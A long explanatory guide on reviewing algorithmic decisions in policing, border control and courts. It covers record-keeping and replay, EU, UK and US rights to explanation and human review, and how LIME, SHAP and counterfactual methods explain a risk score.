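If identical inputs give different outputs, the cause is randomness. Some models draw random numbers as they run, and a technician can repeat the original sequence if the log includes the seed, the number that started it. Others vary because computers round at each step of a long calculation, and processors that share the work may add the parts in a different order each time. The differences are usually tiny, but they can matter near a threshold. If the threshold is 0.70, a score of 0.7001 on the day triggers an alert, but a score of 0.6999 on replay does not.

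If the runs agree with one another but not with the log, something has probably changed. The vendor may have updated the model without changing its version number. Someone may have corrected an input, or a watchlist may have gained or lost names since the search. Unique identifiers help to narrow down the cause. appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* recommends them for datasets and for the run that produced a model, so that a developer can trace how the model was produced. An agency can also store a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code computed from its contents that will almost certainly differ if anyone has altered the file. The logged output may also not be the model's, because a clerk mistyped it or an official overrode it.

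A mismatch shows that the reviewer does not yet have the model and data that produced the output, so they should not rely on any explanation computed from the material they have. It does not show that the decision was wrong.

Reproducing a score does not show that the decision was right. Northpointe could have rerun Rodríguez's form and got the same high score, because the disputed answer was part of the stored input. A rerun also does not check whether the official misread a correctly calculated score.

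A match gives the reviewer a working copy of the original system. The technician can then correct one input and run the case again to see whether the mistake changed the result. Rodríguez had to approximate that check using another prisoner's reassessment.

### A passenger alert from start to finish

Suppose a woman books a return trip to Brussels four months ahead. On March 3, the day before departure, the airline cancels her outbound flight and moves her to another. Its software creates a new booking dated March 3, with no return leg. The Passenger Information Unit, the office that screens airline data, keeps a full record of what follows.

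| March 4 | Entry |
|---|---|
| 09:12 | Booking file arrives from the airline: one-way, booked March 3 |
| 09:13 | Model version 4.2, with a threshold of 0.70, returns 0.76 and issues an alert |
| 09:40 | Unit officer opens the alert. The screen shows "high" and the booking details, but no score |
| 09:43 | Officer writes "late one-way booking" and sends the alert to the border police |
| 15:20 | Border officers question the woman and search her luggage |
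| 17:50 | Officers release her, having found nothing, and add a note to her file |

She complains, and a reviewer takes up the case in June. By then the unit has moved to version 5.0, which gives the stored booking a score of 0.58, below the threshold. But the unit kept version 4.2, which returns 0.76 on every run, so the reviewer can see that the March score was the model's normal output for this input. With only version 5.0, the reviewer might have concluded that the software had malfunctioned in March.

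The reviewer next checks the input. The woman produces her original confirmation, and the airline confirms that it moved her to the new flight. When the reviewer restores the original booking date and the return leg, version 4.2 returns 0.41, so there would have been no alert without the misleading booking file.

The reviewer must also assess the officer's check. The CJEU requires an individual check of each hit, and according to the log, this one took three minutes. That might be enough to dismiss an obvious mistake, but the officer's reason only repeated two facts that the model had already used. The officer apparently did not ask the airline for the booking history, which would have explained both. The record contains no other ground for suspicion. It also shows where the alert was sent, so the reviewer knows to look for copies with the border police and for the note on the passenger's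 file.

If the unit had kept only a link to the booking, and the airline had merged the two bookings in April, the reviewer would have run the merged booking through version 4.2 and got 0.41, but found 0.76 in the log. The reviewer would have had no way to tell whether the data had changed or the model had failed.

### Logging duties in Europe and police practice in Britain

European law will require some of these records. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. This requirement takes effect in December 2027 for most police and border uses. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring of the system in use. The appliedAI Institute points out that the Act otherwise gives no specific guidance on which data to record.

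The exception is remote biometric identification, which includes police face searches. Its logs must record at least when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. This minimum does not include the model version, the threshold, the raw score or the official's reasons. An agency that recorded only the minimum could identify who verified a match but could not reproduce the search.

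Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, an agency that uses a high-risk system must keep the logs it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose, and at least six months. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* sets out the same minimum for the companies that provide the systems. Other laws can change the period, and data protection law in particular may require earlier deletion.

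Six months is a short time to keep logs in criminal cases. Angela Lipps was in jail for most of that length of time, and the face search came before her arrest. An agency that kept the search log for only six months might have deleted it before her lawyers knew what to ask for. Anyone who suspects an algorithmic error should ask the agency and the vendor to preserve their logs at once, even before deciding whether to bring a challenge.

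Article 26 also requires police to document each face search of recorded images in the relevant police file, which may well be kept longer than the log. They must show this record on request to the data protection and market surveillance authorities, though they may withhold sensitive operational data.

The UK is outside the AI Act, but its data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has audited how police use face recognition. Winson reports the ICO's findings, published in August 2026, in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. Compliance was inconsistent across five forces in England and Wales. One area for improvement was keeping clear records of what personal information forces use, where it comes from, how they use it and whom they share it with. The ICO made 107 recommendations in total, and the forces accepted every one at least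 in part.

Compliance was better for live face recognition, which scans people as they pass a camera, than for retrospective searches of stored images, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. This is worrying for reviewing decisions afterwards, because retrospective searches led to the arrests of both Williams and Lipps.

Some record-keeping faults are mundane. ICO's *Executive summary of the South Wales Police and Gwent Police audit report* (2025) rates most of the two forces' retrospective use of face recognition highly. But it calls for South Wales Police to document retention periods consistently for live face recognition and to show full version information on its policies. Without that information, a reviewer may not know which rules applied on the day, or whether a missing record was deleted on schedule.

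ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that Essex Police identified possible accuracy and bias risks in its live face recognition and paused its use before the force was audited. A force in that position needs its deployment records to find anyone it may already have stopped because of a faulty match.

The audits examined data protection, so they do not show whether any of the five forces could replay a particular search. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promises new legislation and an independent watchdog that could check this.

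### Police reports drafted by language models

A reviewer often relies on the police report to learn what an officer saw and why the officer acted. Language models now write the first draft of some of these reports from the audio of the officer's body camera, and the officer must review and finalize the draft (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025).

This makes it harder to tell what the officer remembers. If the final report says that a man "pulled away" during a search, the officer may have remembered this and written it down, or the software may have inferred it from the sounds of a struggle and the officer left it in. The difference matters if the officer's account is the basis for a charge.

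A replay is also less useful here than for a risk score. Language models commonly generate text with some randomness, so the same audio can produce a different draft each time. A new draft is therefore a poor substitute for an original that nobody saved.

California's SB 524, which the governor signed in October 2025, requires police agencies that use AI to write a report to keep the first draft for as long as they keep the final version. The agency must also identify the person who created the report and the footage it was based on, according to the California Senate's announcement. Every page must name the AI program and state prominently that AI wrote the report in whole or in part, according to *SB 524* (2025), a summary by the law firm LCW. The officer must sign the final version.

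An earlier version of the law would have required the software to retain every change to the report and identify who made it (California Legislature, 2025). Amendments then narrowed the audit trail, according to a later legislative analysis (California Legislature, 2025). A reviewer can compare the first draft with the signed report, but may not be able to tell when each change was made or whether a supervisor made it.

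The definition of a first draft could leave another gap. A California Legislature analysis defines it as the initial document or narrative "produced solely by AI". If an officer rejects that draft, adds instructions and generates another, the law may not require the agency to keep the second one, even if most of the final report comes from it. The amendments also provide that a draft is not the officer's official statement, so a defense lawyer who finds an error in the draft can't present the draft as the officer's own account. The lawyer can still ask why the officer did or didn't change it.

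Products have not always made it easy to compare an AI draft with the final report. Gov1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing* names Axon's Draft One among the tools the law covers. Before the governor signed the bill, EFF, a digital rights group that supported it, wrote that companies had deliberately built the technology to obscure which parts of a report AI had written. EFF expects the saved drafts to let judges and defense lawyers see which parts the officer wrote.

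The original draft of a police report survives only if the software saves it, or the officer exports it, before editing begins. Outside California, a reviewer should ask the agency which product and settings it used on the day of the report, and ask the vendor whether a draft still exists. If neither has one, the body-camera footage is the best remaining check on the report, though it captures only what the camera and microphone picked up.

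## What the law lets a person or a court demand

Whether an agency must hand over a record, such as a saved search log or the first draft of a police report, depends partly on who is asking. A criminal defendant can use discovery, the procedure for obtaining evidence from the prosecution. A traveler whom border officers questioned and released has no criminal case, so she must rely on data protection law or bring a claim herself. Judges and regulators can often see material that neither the defendant nor the traveler can.

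In the EU, what a person or court can demand also depends on what the agency was doing. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers most organizations, including an immigration office deciding on a visa. The Law Enforcement Directive, *Directive (EU) 2016/680* (2016), covers authorities that process personal data to prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes or to carry out sentences. It gives people fewer rights than the GDPR. It works through national legislation, so a reviewer also has to read the national version. The United States has no comparable general law, and defendants there rely mostly on the Constitution and on discovery rules. The UK kept both European regimes when it left the EU and rewrote their provisions on automated decisions in 2025.

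### Notice that an algorithm played a part

People seldom ask for a score they don't know exists, but the GDPR requires an organization that makes a fully automated decision about someone to tell them so. The person can also ask, and Cooper and Oberschelp de Meneses (2025) note in *EU AI Act and GDPR* that the organization must then say whether it used automated decision-making and explain the logic involved.

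Police have no matching duty. Article 13 of the Law Enforcement Directive makes them tell people who they are, why they process data and where to complain, but it does not mention algorithms. From December 2027, the AI Act will impose a broader duty on agencies that use certain high-risk systems to make decisions, or to help make them, to inform the people concerned. But for law enforcement uses, the paragraph (reproduced by activeMind.legal) refers back to Article 13 of the directive. An immigration office may therefore have to tell an applicant about a risk score even where a detective would not have to tell a suspect.

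American defendants usually learn that a tool was used from the case file, if the file mentions it. A 2024 White House memorandum told federal agencies to notify people when AI contributed to an adverse decision about them. Its 2025 replacement, M-25-21, left that requirement out. In the UK, police must, with some exceptions, give a person information about a significant decision that software made alone. No similar rule covers a score that an officer consulted. A defense lawyer should therefore ask whether any software produced a score, match or alert about the client, and name the other agencies that might have run it.

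### An explanation of the decision

Europe's leading judgment on explanations, in a case about a phone contract, gives the fullest account so far of what an adequate explanation contains. It interprets the GDPR, so it does not directly govern police acting under the Law Enforcement Directive.

An Austrian phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman the court calls CK after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. When she asked how it had reached that rating, the agency said it had weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally. It also sent her a score that indicated very good credit. A court in Vienna appointed an expert, who thought she needed at least the data used, the formula, the value the formula had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value.

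In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that a person can demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough on its own. The explanation is meant to let the person give their side and contest the decision, and CK could not have worked out what to dispute from a page of coefficients. She had to be able to understand which of her data the agency had used and how. The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court could accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. It also held that complexity does not justify giving no explanation.

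The words "actually applied" matter for black-box models because a post hoc explanation can be clear and still misdescribe the model. Dun & Bradstreet had to account for the gap between the good score it showed CK and the bad one that lost her the contract. By the same reasoning, a clear but inaccurate explanation would arguably breach the GDPR, though the judgment gives no method for detecting one.

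A person has a weaker claim to an explanation under the Law Enforcement Directive than under the GDPR. Article 11, reproduced as *Automated individual decision-making*, prohibits fully automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless EU or national law authorizes them with appropriate safeguards. The only safeguard it specifies is the right to human intervention. One of the directive's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that guide interpretation, mentions an explanation. The CJEU relied on a similar GDPR recital in CK's case, but it could tie that recital to an article that grants access to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the directive has no such article. A suspect would have to argue from national law or from the right to an effective remedy, as in the passengers' case.

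Article 86 of the AI Act could fill part of the gap. It covers decisions that an agency takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, so it applies even if an official makes the final choice. The system must be on the Act's Annex III list, which includes many uses in policing, border control and the courts. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation from the agency, which cannot simply refer them to the vendor.

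The explanation has to cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. From such an explanation, Angela Lipps could have learned which image led to her name and what else detectives had relied on, but not necessarily why the software rated the faces as similar.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* sets out three limits on the right to an explanation. The right does not cover safety systems for critical infrastructure such as power and water. EU or national law can restrict it, which leaves room for exceptions to protect investigations. It also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc argues that this last limit makes the right secondary to the GDPR and reduces its practical effect. That criticism is fair for credit or hiring but less convincing for policing, where the GDPR right is usually unavailable.

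### Whether Article 86 already applies

In July 2026 the EU postponed much of the AI Act. The dates below come from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* and the provisions it amended.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI |
| August 2, 2026 | Provisions without a date of their own |
| December 2, 2027 | Classification rules, technical requirements and most duties of vendors and agencies, for systems on the Annex III list |
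| August 2, 2028 | The same rules for high-risk systems in regulated products |
| August 2, 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

According to the legislation's text, Article 86 has applied since August 2, 2026, because the amending regulation postpones only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The *Article 86* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the same date. An agency that refuses to explain a decision because "the high-risk rules start in 2027" is therefore citing the wrong provision.

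The rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) points out, so an agency could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk yet. But Article 86 refers to the Annex III list itself. The regulation justifies the delay mainly by the lack of technical standards and national authorities, though an agency needs no technical standard to say what part a score played in its decision.

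The other argument, based on the amended Article 111(2), is stronger. That provision applies "this Regulation" to operators of older high-risk systems only if the design changes significantly after the postponed rules take effect. For listed systems, "older" means on the market or in service before December 2, 2027. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 regardless. Read literally, this exempts nearly every tool now in use from Article 86 and the rest of the Act, except its bans. A recital describes the grace period in terms of vendors, extra requirements and certification, which suggests that lawmakers were not thinking about explanations to individuals, but a recital cannot override the article. A person can request an explanation now and cite the date in Article 113, but may well lose if the agency relies on Article 111.

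### The inputs

People have a better chance of seeing their own data than of learning how a model used it. The GDPR entitles them to a copy of the personal data an organization holds about them, a right the CJEU treated as separate from the right to an explanation. The copy can include a model's outputs, so if CK had never received the profile the phone company saw, she could ask for that too.

The Law Enforcement Directive also gives people access to their data, including any available information about where it came from, and lets them have mistakes corrected. But national law may allow police to refuse access, in whole or in part, where it would obstruct an inquiry, prejudice an investigation, endanger public or national security, or harm someone else's rights. Police must normally put the refusal and the reasons in writing, though they can leave out the reasons if stating them would cause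 the same harm.

If an authority refuses to show a person their data, the data protection regulator can check the file on the person's behalf. Suppose the passenger who flew to Brussels asks for her booking record and the Passenger Information Unit refuses, to avoid revealing how it screens people. The regulator could open the record and see that the return leg was missing, but it might tell her only that it had carried out the check. In a Belgian case in 2023, the CJEU held that a person can take the regulator to court over the outcome of such a check.

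UK law gives people a similar right to see police data about themselves, with similar grounds for refusal and a similar check by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). In the United States, the Privacy Act of 1974 lets citizens and permanent residents see and correct many federal records about themselves, but criminal law enforcement agencies can exempt whole record systems. Defendants can usually get more information through discovery.

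Sometimes the person's own data aren't enough to check a score. Glenn Rodríguez had to compare his form with other prisoners' forms. In CK's case the expert proposed a similar comparison, using a list of scores that the same rule produced in the six months before and after hers. Where such a list contains other people's data, the CJEU has ruled that a court or regulator should see it first and decide how much the person may have.

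### The model itself

Vendors usually refuse to disclose a model on the ground that it is a trade secret. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* still allows that defense, but an organization that considers the information protected must give it to the regulator or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much to pass on. Austrian law had excluded access as a rule whenever it would compromise a business secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion, because the regulator or the court must weigh the interests in each case.

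Article 77 of the AI Act also lets public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, including equality bodies and some ombudsmen, request documentation about a system when their work requires it. Since the July 2026 amendments, they send the request to the national market surveillance authority, which must obtain the material from the vendor or agency if necessary. The amendments leave these bodies' other powers to demand information intact. Those powers may be more useful for now, because vendors do not yet have to produce most of the documentation, and the Future of Privacy Forum found that several countries had yet to appoint the authorities concerned.

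The best-known decision in the United States favored secrecy. Police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting in 2013. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included high-risk scores from COMPAS, the tool later used on Rodríguez. The judge cited the scores and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not test the scores' accuracy because Northpointe would not reveal how it calculated them.

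In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence, although the judge had considered his COMPAS risk score. It reasoned that Loomis could check his answers and the public records behind the score, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. Under the ruling, a risk score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and a judge who uses one must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports containing COMPAS scores must warn judges, among other things, that the vendor keeps the weights secret and that some studies have questioned whether such tools disproportionately rate minority offenders as higher risk.

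Checking the inputs shows whether the data were right but not whether the rule was acceptable, which was the question Loomis could not get answered. The warnings don't help much either, since a judge who learns that the weights are secret still doesn't know how far to discount the score. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court had asked both sides how COMPAS worked and received few answers. The court had nevertheless turned down Northpointe's request to file a brief. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

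*State v. Arteaga* (2023) had the opposite outcome. New Jersey detectives were investigating an armed robbery at a store, and a search by the state's intelligence center found no match for the robber's face. They then turned to the New York City police, whose system returned Francisco Arteaga as a possible match, and witnesses picked him out of photo arrays. His lawyers asked for details of the search, including the software's name and version, its error rates, the original and edited photos, the other candidates it had returned, and the analyst's qualifications. The trial judge denied the request.

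The appeals court reversed that ruling. It held that the defense needed the material to test the search's reliability, to question the witnesses' identifications and to argue that someone else was the robber. The court considered the technology so new that nobody could say whether the material would help Arteaga without seeing it. For example, if a ranked list of candidates showed that another man scored higher than Arteaga, his lawyers would want to know whether detectives had investigated that man.

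The two rulings come from different states, and neither binds courts elsewhere. Arteaga was still awaiting trial, the stage when a defendant's claim to evidence is strongest, and the face search had led detectives to him. Loomis had already pleaded guilty, and the judge could justify the sentence by his record and conduct. A defense lawyer asking for a model's details should therefore show how much the case depends on its output. Asking for specific items also helps, because a court can order the release of a candidate list or an error rate without deciding the harder dispute over source code.

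In the UK, an agency can break the law if it accepts a manufacturer's secrecy instead of checking the software for bias. In a case brought by Ed Bridges, a campaigner from Cardiff, the Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully. One reason was that the force had never satisfied itself that the software was free of unacceptable racial or sex bias. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data confidential for commercial reasons. The judges found that understandable but held that the force still had its own legal duty to investigate.

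### Review by a human

Under the GDPR, a person who can contest a fully automated decision can also have a human intervene and put their side of the case. Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive guarantees only the right to human intervention.

The reviewer must do more than confirm that the computer produced a result. Biltgen (2024), a CJEU judge, began a speech on automated and semi-automated decisions with a case about the Schengen Information System, a database of alerts shared by European border and police forces. Spain had turned away two Algerian men, both married to Spanish citizens, because Germany had listed them in the system. In 2006 the CJEU held that Spain should first have checked whether each man posed a genuine, present and sufficiently serious threat. The ruling depended on the special protection EU law gives to citizens' families, so it does not cover every traveler.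 But it shows a court requiring officials to look beyond the alert itself, even though the decision was never fully automated.

Memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, governs how US federal agencies use AI. AI counts as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on someone's rights or safety. Agencies using high-impact AI must give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate, and they had a year to comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive the requirement in writing, for example if it would seriously impede critical operations. The memorandum does not cover national security systems, state courts or local police, so it would not have helped Loomis, Arteaga or Lipps. Because it is an instruction to agencies, an affected person probably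 could not sue to enforce it.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the rules on fully automated decisions. Previously, police could make significant decisions this way only if the law required or authorized it. Other organizations could also do so if a contract made it necessary or the person had explicitly consented. Eduverse's *Rights of the data subject* reproduces the general rules as they stood in June 2026. These now mostly permit such decisions with safeguards, and a parallel set of rules governs police. A person must be able to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as biometric data used for identification.

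Police can withhold these safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation or national security. If they do, they must reconsider the decision themselves as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The person might not know this has happened, and has no chance to point out an error, such as a record that belongs to someone else.

In England and Wales, a person can also seek judicial review, asking the High Court to rule that a public body acted unlawfully, irrationally or unfairly, whether a human or an algorithm made the decision. The claimant needs the court's permission and must apply promptly, normally within three months at the latest. The public body then has a duty of candor, so it must explain its reasoning and disclose relevant facts even if they damage its case. For someone challenging an opaque score, that duty may be more useful than a data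 request. But the judges decide whether the process was lawful and generally do not substitute their own view of the risk. If they quash a decision, the agency can often decide again and may lawfully reach the same result.

### When an official has the last word

Most of the rights to explanation and human review described here apply only if software made the decision alone. Public-safety tools usually advise an official, so these rights seldom apply. In *Right not to be subject to automated decision making*, guidance based on the older UK rules, the ICO says that police rarely use fully automated decisions that lead to an adverse outcome.

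In the Brussels example, an officer had checked the passenger's alert, however briefly, so the unit could say that a human had decided, and Article 11 would then give her no protection. An agency can avoid most of its obligations by adding an official who changes very little.

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole, at least under the GDPR, in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if whoever receives it "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could say it had decided nothing, and the lender could say it did not know how the score worked. Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive uses similar wording, so a suspect could make the same argument about a risk score or an alert. The argument is less certain to succeed there, because police can point to the individual checks that other laws require of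 them. Under UK law, the test is whether human involvement was "meaningful", and decision-makers must consider how far they relied on profiling.

Article 86 of the AI Act and M-25-21 avoid much of the problem because both can apply when a human makes the final decision. But the AI Act has a grace period for older systems, and M-25-21 allows waivers and covers only federal agencies.

A reviewer should find out early what the official contributed to the decision. The case log is useful for this, and so are figures for the whole office. If its officers forwarded all 2,000 alerts last year, the person challenging the decision has a good argument that the software was making the decisions.

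## Explaining a single risk score

A reviewer with the stored inputs and a working copy of the model can rerun the case, but will only get the same score. To find out which inputs mattered, a technician has to vary some of them and see how the score changes. Four common ways of doing this are LIME, Shapley values, counterfactual search and anchors. These methods are designed to find different things, so two of them can give different main reasons for the same score without either being wrong.

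Suppose a court uses a model with two inputs. The letter a is 1 if the defendant has missed a court date and 0 if not, and b is 1 if another charge is pending and 0 if not. The formula is:

score = 10 + 20a + 10b + 30ab

The court treats any score above 50 as "high risk". Only four scores are possible:

| Missed court date | Pending charge | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10 |
| Yes | No | 30 |
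| No | Yes | 20 |
| Yes | Yes | 70 (high risk) |

A missed court date adds 20 points by itself, and a pending charge adds 10. A defendant with both gets another 30 points for the combination, which brings her score to 70. The formula doesn't assign those 30 points to either factor, and the explanation methods differ mainly in how they treat those points.

This formula is short enough to understand without a post hoc method, but it makes a good example because a reader can check every answer against the formula, whereas a technician working on a black box sees only the scores.

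### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, finds a simple formula that behaves like the model for cases close to the one being explained. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the method, which works with any model because it needs only the outputs. It is a form of feature attribution, which explains a score by dividing it among the inputs.

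The technician makes many altered copies of the person's record, each with some inputs removed or replaced, and runs them through the black-box model. Each copy gets a weight, which is smaller the more the copy differs from the original. The technician then looks for the simple formula g that comes closest to the black-box model f on these copies, by making this sum as small as possible:

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]²

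Here z is a copy and π(z) is its weight. The simple formula may only add or subtract a fixed number of points for each input, and the technician usually limits how many inputs it includes, so that people can read it.

For the defendant who scored 70, suppose the technician tries all four combinations equally often. A copy with one factor removed counts half as much as the original, and a copy with both removed counts a quarter as much. The best simple formula then gives 40 points to the missed court date and 30 to the pending charge. Other weights give other answers:

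| Weight of a copy with one change / two changes | Missed court date | Pending charge | Simple formula's score for the defendant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1 | 35 | 25 | 62.5 |
| 1/2 / 1/4 | 40 | 30 | 66.7 |
| 1/4 / 1/16 | 44 | 34 | 68.8 |

As the weights of the altered copies shrink further, the points approach 50 and 40, the amounts the score would fall if the technician removed only the missed court date or only the pending charge. They add up to 90, more than the whole score, because each includes the 30 points for the combination. LIME's numbers therefore show how strongly each input affects the score near this case, but a reviewer can't add them up to get the score.

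A formula that only adds points cannot reproduce the combination, so it must be wrong for some cases. With the middle set of weights, it is off by about 3 points for the defendant and 13 points for someone with neither factor. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful formula of this type if the model behaves irregularly even close to the case. They suggest estimating how well the formula fits and reporting the estimate with the explanation. A reviewer should ask for this estimate and for the weights.

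The altered copies are usually a random sample, so two runs on the same case can also give different points. *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (Chugh, Prasad and Shah, 2026) describes newer versions of LIME that attach a measure of uncertainty to each input's points.

LIME is useful for finding irrelevant inputs that a model relies on. Ribeiro's team trained a model to distinguish online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of the test posts correctly. LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which are unrelated to either subject. In a risk tool, the equivalent might be the format of a case number. With 5,000 altered copies, a laptop took less than three seconds to explain one output of a model with 1,000 decision trees, so a vendor would struggle to refuse on grounds of cost.

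### Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a shared cost among the players. Applied to a risk score, it measures how much each input contributed to the gap between a person's score and a reference score.

The technician starts with a reference person and switches the inputs one at a time to the defendant's values, noting how far the score moves at each step. The size of a step can depend on the order, so the technician goes through every possible order and takes the average. If the reference person has neither factor, the calculation is:

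| Order | Missed court date adds | Pending charge adds |
|---|---|---|
| Missed court date first | 30 − 10 = 20 | 70 − 30 = 40 |
| Pending charge first | 70 − 20 = 50 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Average | 35 | 25 |

The missed court date gets 35 points and the pending charge 25. Together they account for the whole gap between 10 and 70. Averaging gives each factor 15 of the 30 points for the combination.

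For any number of inputs, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

φᵢ is the contribution of input i, and d is the number of inputs. S is a group of other inputs that the technician has already switched to the person's values, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the resulting score. The second bracket is the change in the score when the technician also switches input i. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly that group comes before i, and the sum covers every possible group.

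The number of combinations doubles with each extra input, so nine yes-or-no inputs have 512 and 20 have more than a million. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) offered shortcuts as part of SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), now a standard tool for feature attribution. One shortcut, Kernel SHAP, tries a sample of combinations and fits a simple formula to the results, much as LIME does. But it chooses the weights so that the formula must match both the reference score and the person's actual score. In the example, the formula is 10 + 35a + 25b, which comes to 70 for the defendant.

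### Changing the reference person

The same defendant can also be compared with someone who has missed a court date but has no pending charge, and who therefore scores 30. Both people have missed a court date, so switching that input doesn't change the score, whichever input is switched first. The pending charge accounts for all 40 points of the gap. The missed court date, which was the main factor in the first comparison, contributes nothing here, even though the model and the defendant are the same.

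| Reference | Reference score | Missed court date | Pending charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with neither factor | 10 | 35 | 25 |
| Person with a missed court date only | 30 | 0 | 40 |
| Person with a pending charge only | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| Average over 100 past defendants | 21 | 26 | 23 |

The last row averages the results over a group in which 60 people have neither factor, 20 have only a missed court date, 10 have only a pending charge and 10 have both.

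All four rows are correct. A zero means the defendant and the reference person have the same value for that input, not that the model ignored it. Without the missed court date, the defendant would have scored 20 instead of 70. The same thing happens when the reference person is average in every respect. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives the example of someone of average height and weight, for whom both inputs get zero.

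An agency could therefore make a contested input disappear from an explanation by choosing a reference person with the same value for that input. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, compare eight versions of the Shapley value and describe those with a fixed reference as highly sensitive to the choice of reference. A reviewer cannot tell what a SHAP chart means unless the reference is stated.

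*The Explanation Game* (2019) proposes that the person who wants the explanation should choose the reference deliberately, because each reference answers a different question. The first row of the table answers "Why did she score higher than someone with a clean record?", and the second answers "Why did she score higher than other people who missed a court date?" In a dispute about a record, the most useful reference is often the same person with the record corrected. If the defendant says that she never missed a court date, that reference is the third row, where the disputed entry accounts for all 50 points.

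The explanation also depends on which output the technician explains. The figures above explain the score, but the official may have seen only the label "high risk". Compared with someone who has neither factor, the defendant gets that label only when both are present, so whichever factor is added second changes the label. Averaged over both orders, the two factors get equal credit, and the missed court date is no longer the main one.

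### Inputs that go together

Two programs called SHAP can also give different results because they may handle "missing" inputs differently. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by averaging the model's scores over people who match the defendant on the inputs already added, rather than using a single reference person. They also offer a simpler calculation that treats the inputs as unrelated to one another.

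Suppose the court's data also record whether a defendant has a fixed address, but the model does not use this information. Half of past defendants missed a court date and half have a pending charge, with no connection between the two. The past defendants without a fixed address are exactly those who missed a court date. The defendant being scored also has no fixed address.

Learning that she has no address is then as informative as learning that she missed a court date. Under Lundberg and Lee's full definition, each of these facts gets 10 points and the pending charge gets 17.5. The simpler calculation gives 0 points to the missing address, 21.25 to the missed court date and 16.25 to the pending charge.

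Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found the same effect in a real model that predicted the progress of diabetes. The model did not use seven of its ten available inputs, but the full definition gave those seven some of the credit. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that an auditor could wrongly conclude that a model depends on a characteristic it never uses. They also think that having several Shapley values to choose from undermines a common argument for SHAP, that it is the only method with certain desirable mathematical properties.

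A reviewer should use the simpler calculation to find out whether the formula uses someone's address. But even if the result is zero, the score can still be related to homelessness. In this example, every homeless defendant has missed a court date, which raises their score and acts as a proxy for having no address.

### Counterfactual search

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactual explanations as a way to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one in future. To find the smallest change that alters the output, the technician has to solve this problem, in the notation that Yacoby and colleagues use:

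minimize d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′

Here x is the person's actual record, x′ is an altered one, and d is the distance between them. The condition f(x′) = y′ means the model must return the desired output for the altered record. In the example, that output is any score of 50 or less.

The defendant would have scored 20 without the missed court date and 30 without the pending charge. Either change would keep her from being rated high risk, and each alters one input, so the two hypothetical records are equally close to hers. A program that returns a single answer must leave one out. Suppose it returns, "Without the pending charge, you would not have been high risk." The defendant admits the charge, so she sees nothing to challenge. But the court sent the notice of her hearing to an old address, and she might have had the missed date removed from her record. The explanation is accurate,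 but it omits the one entry she could have contested.

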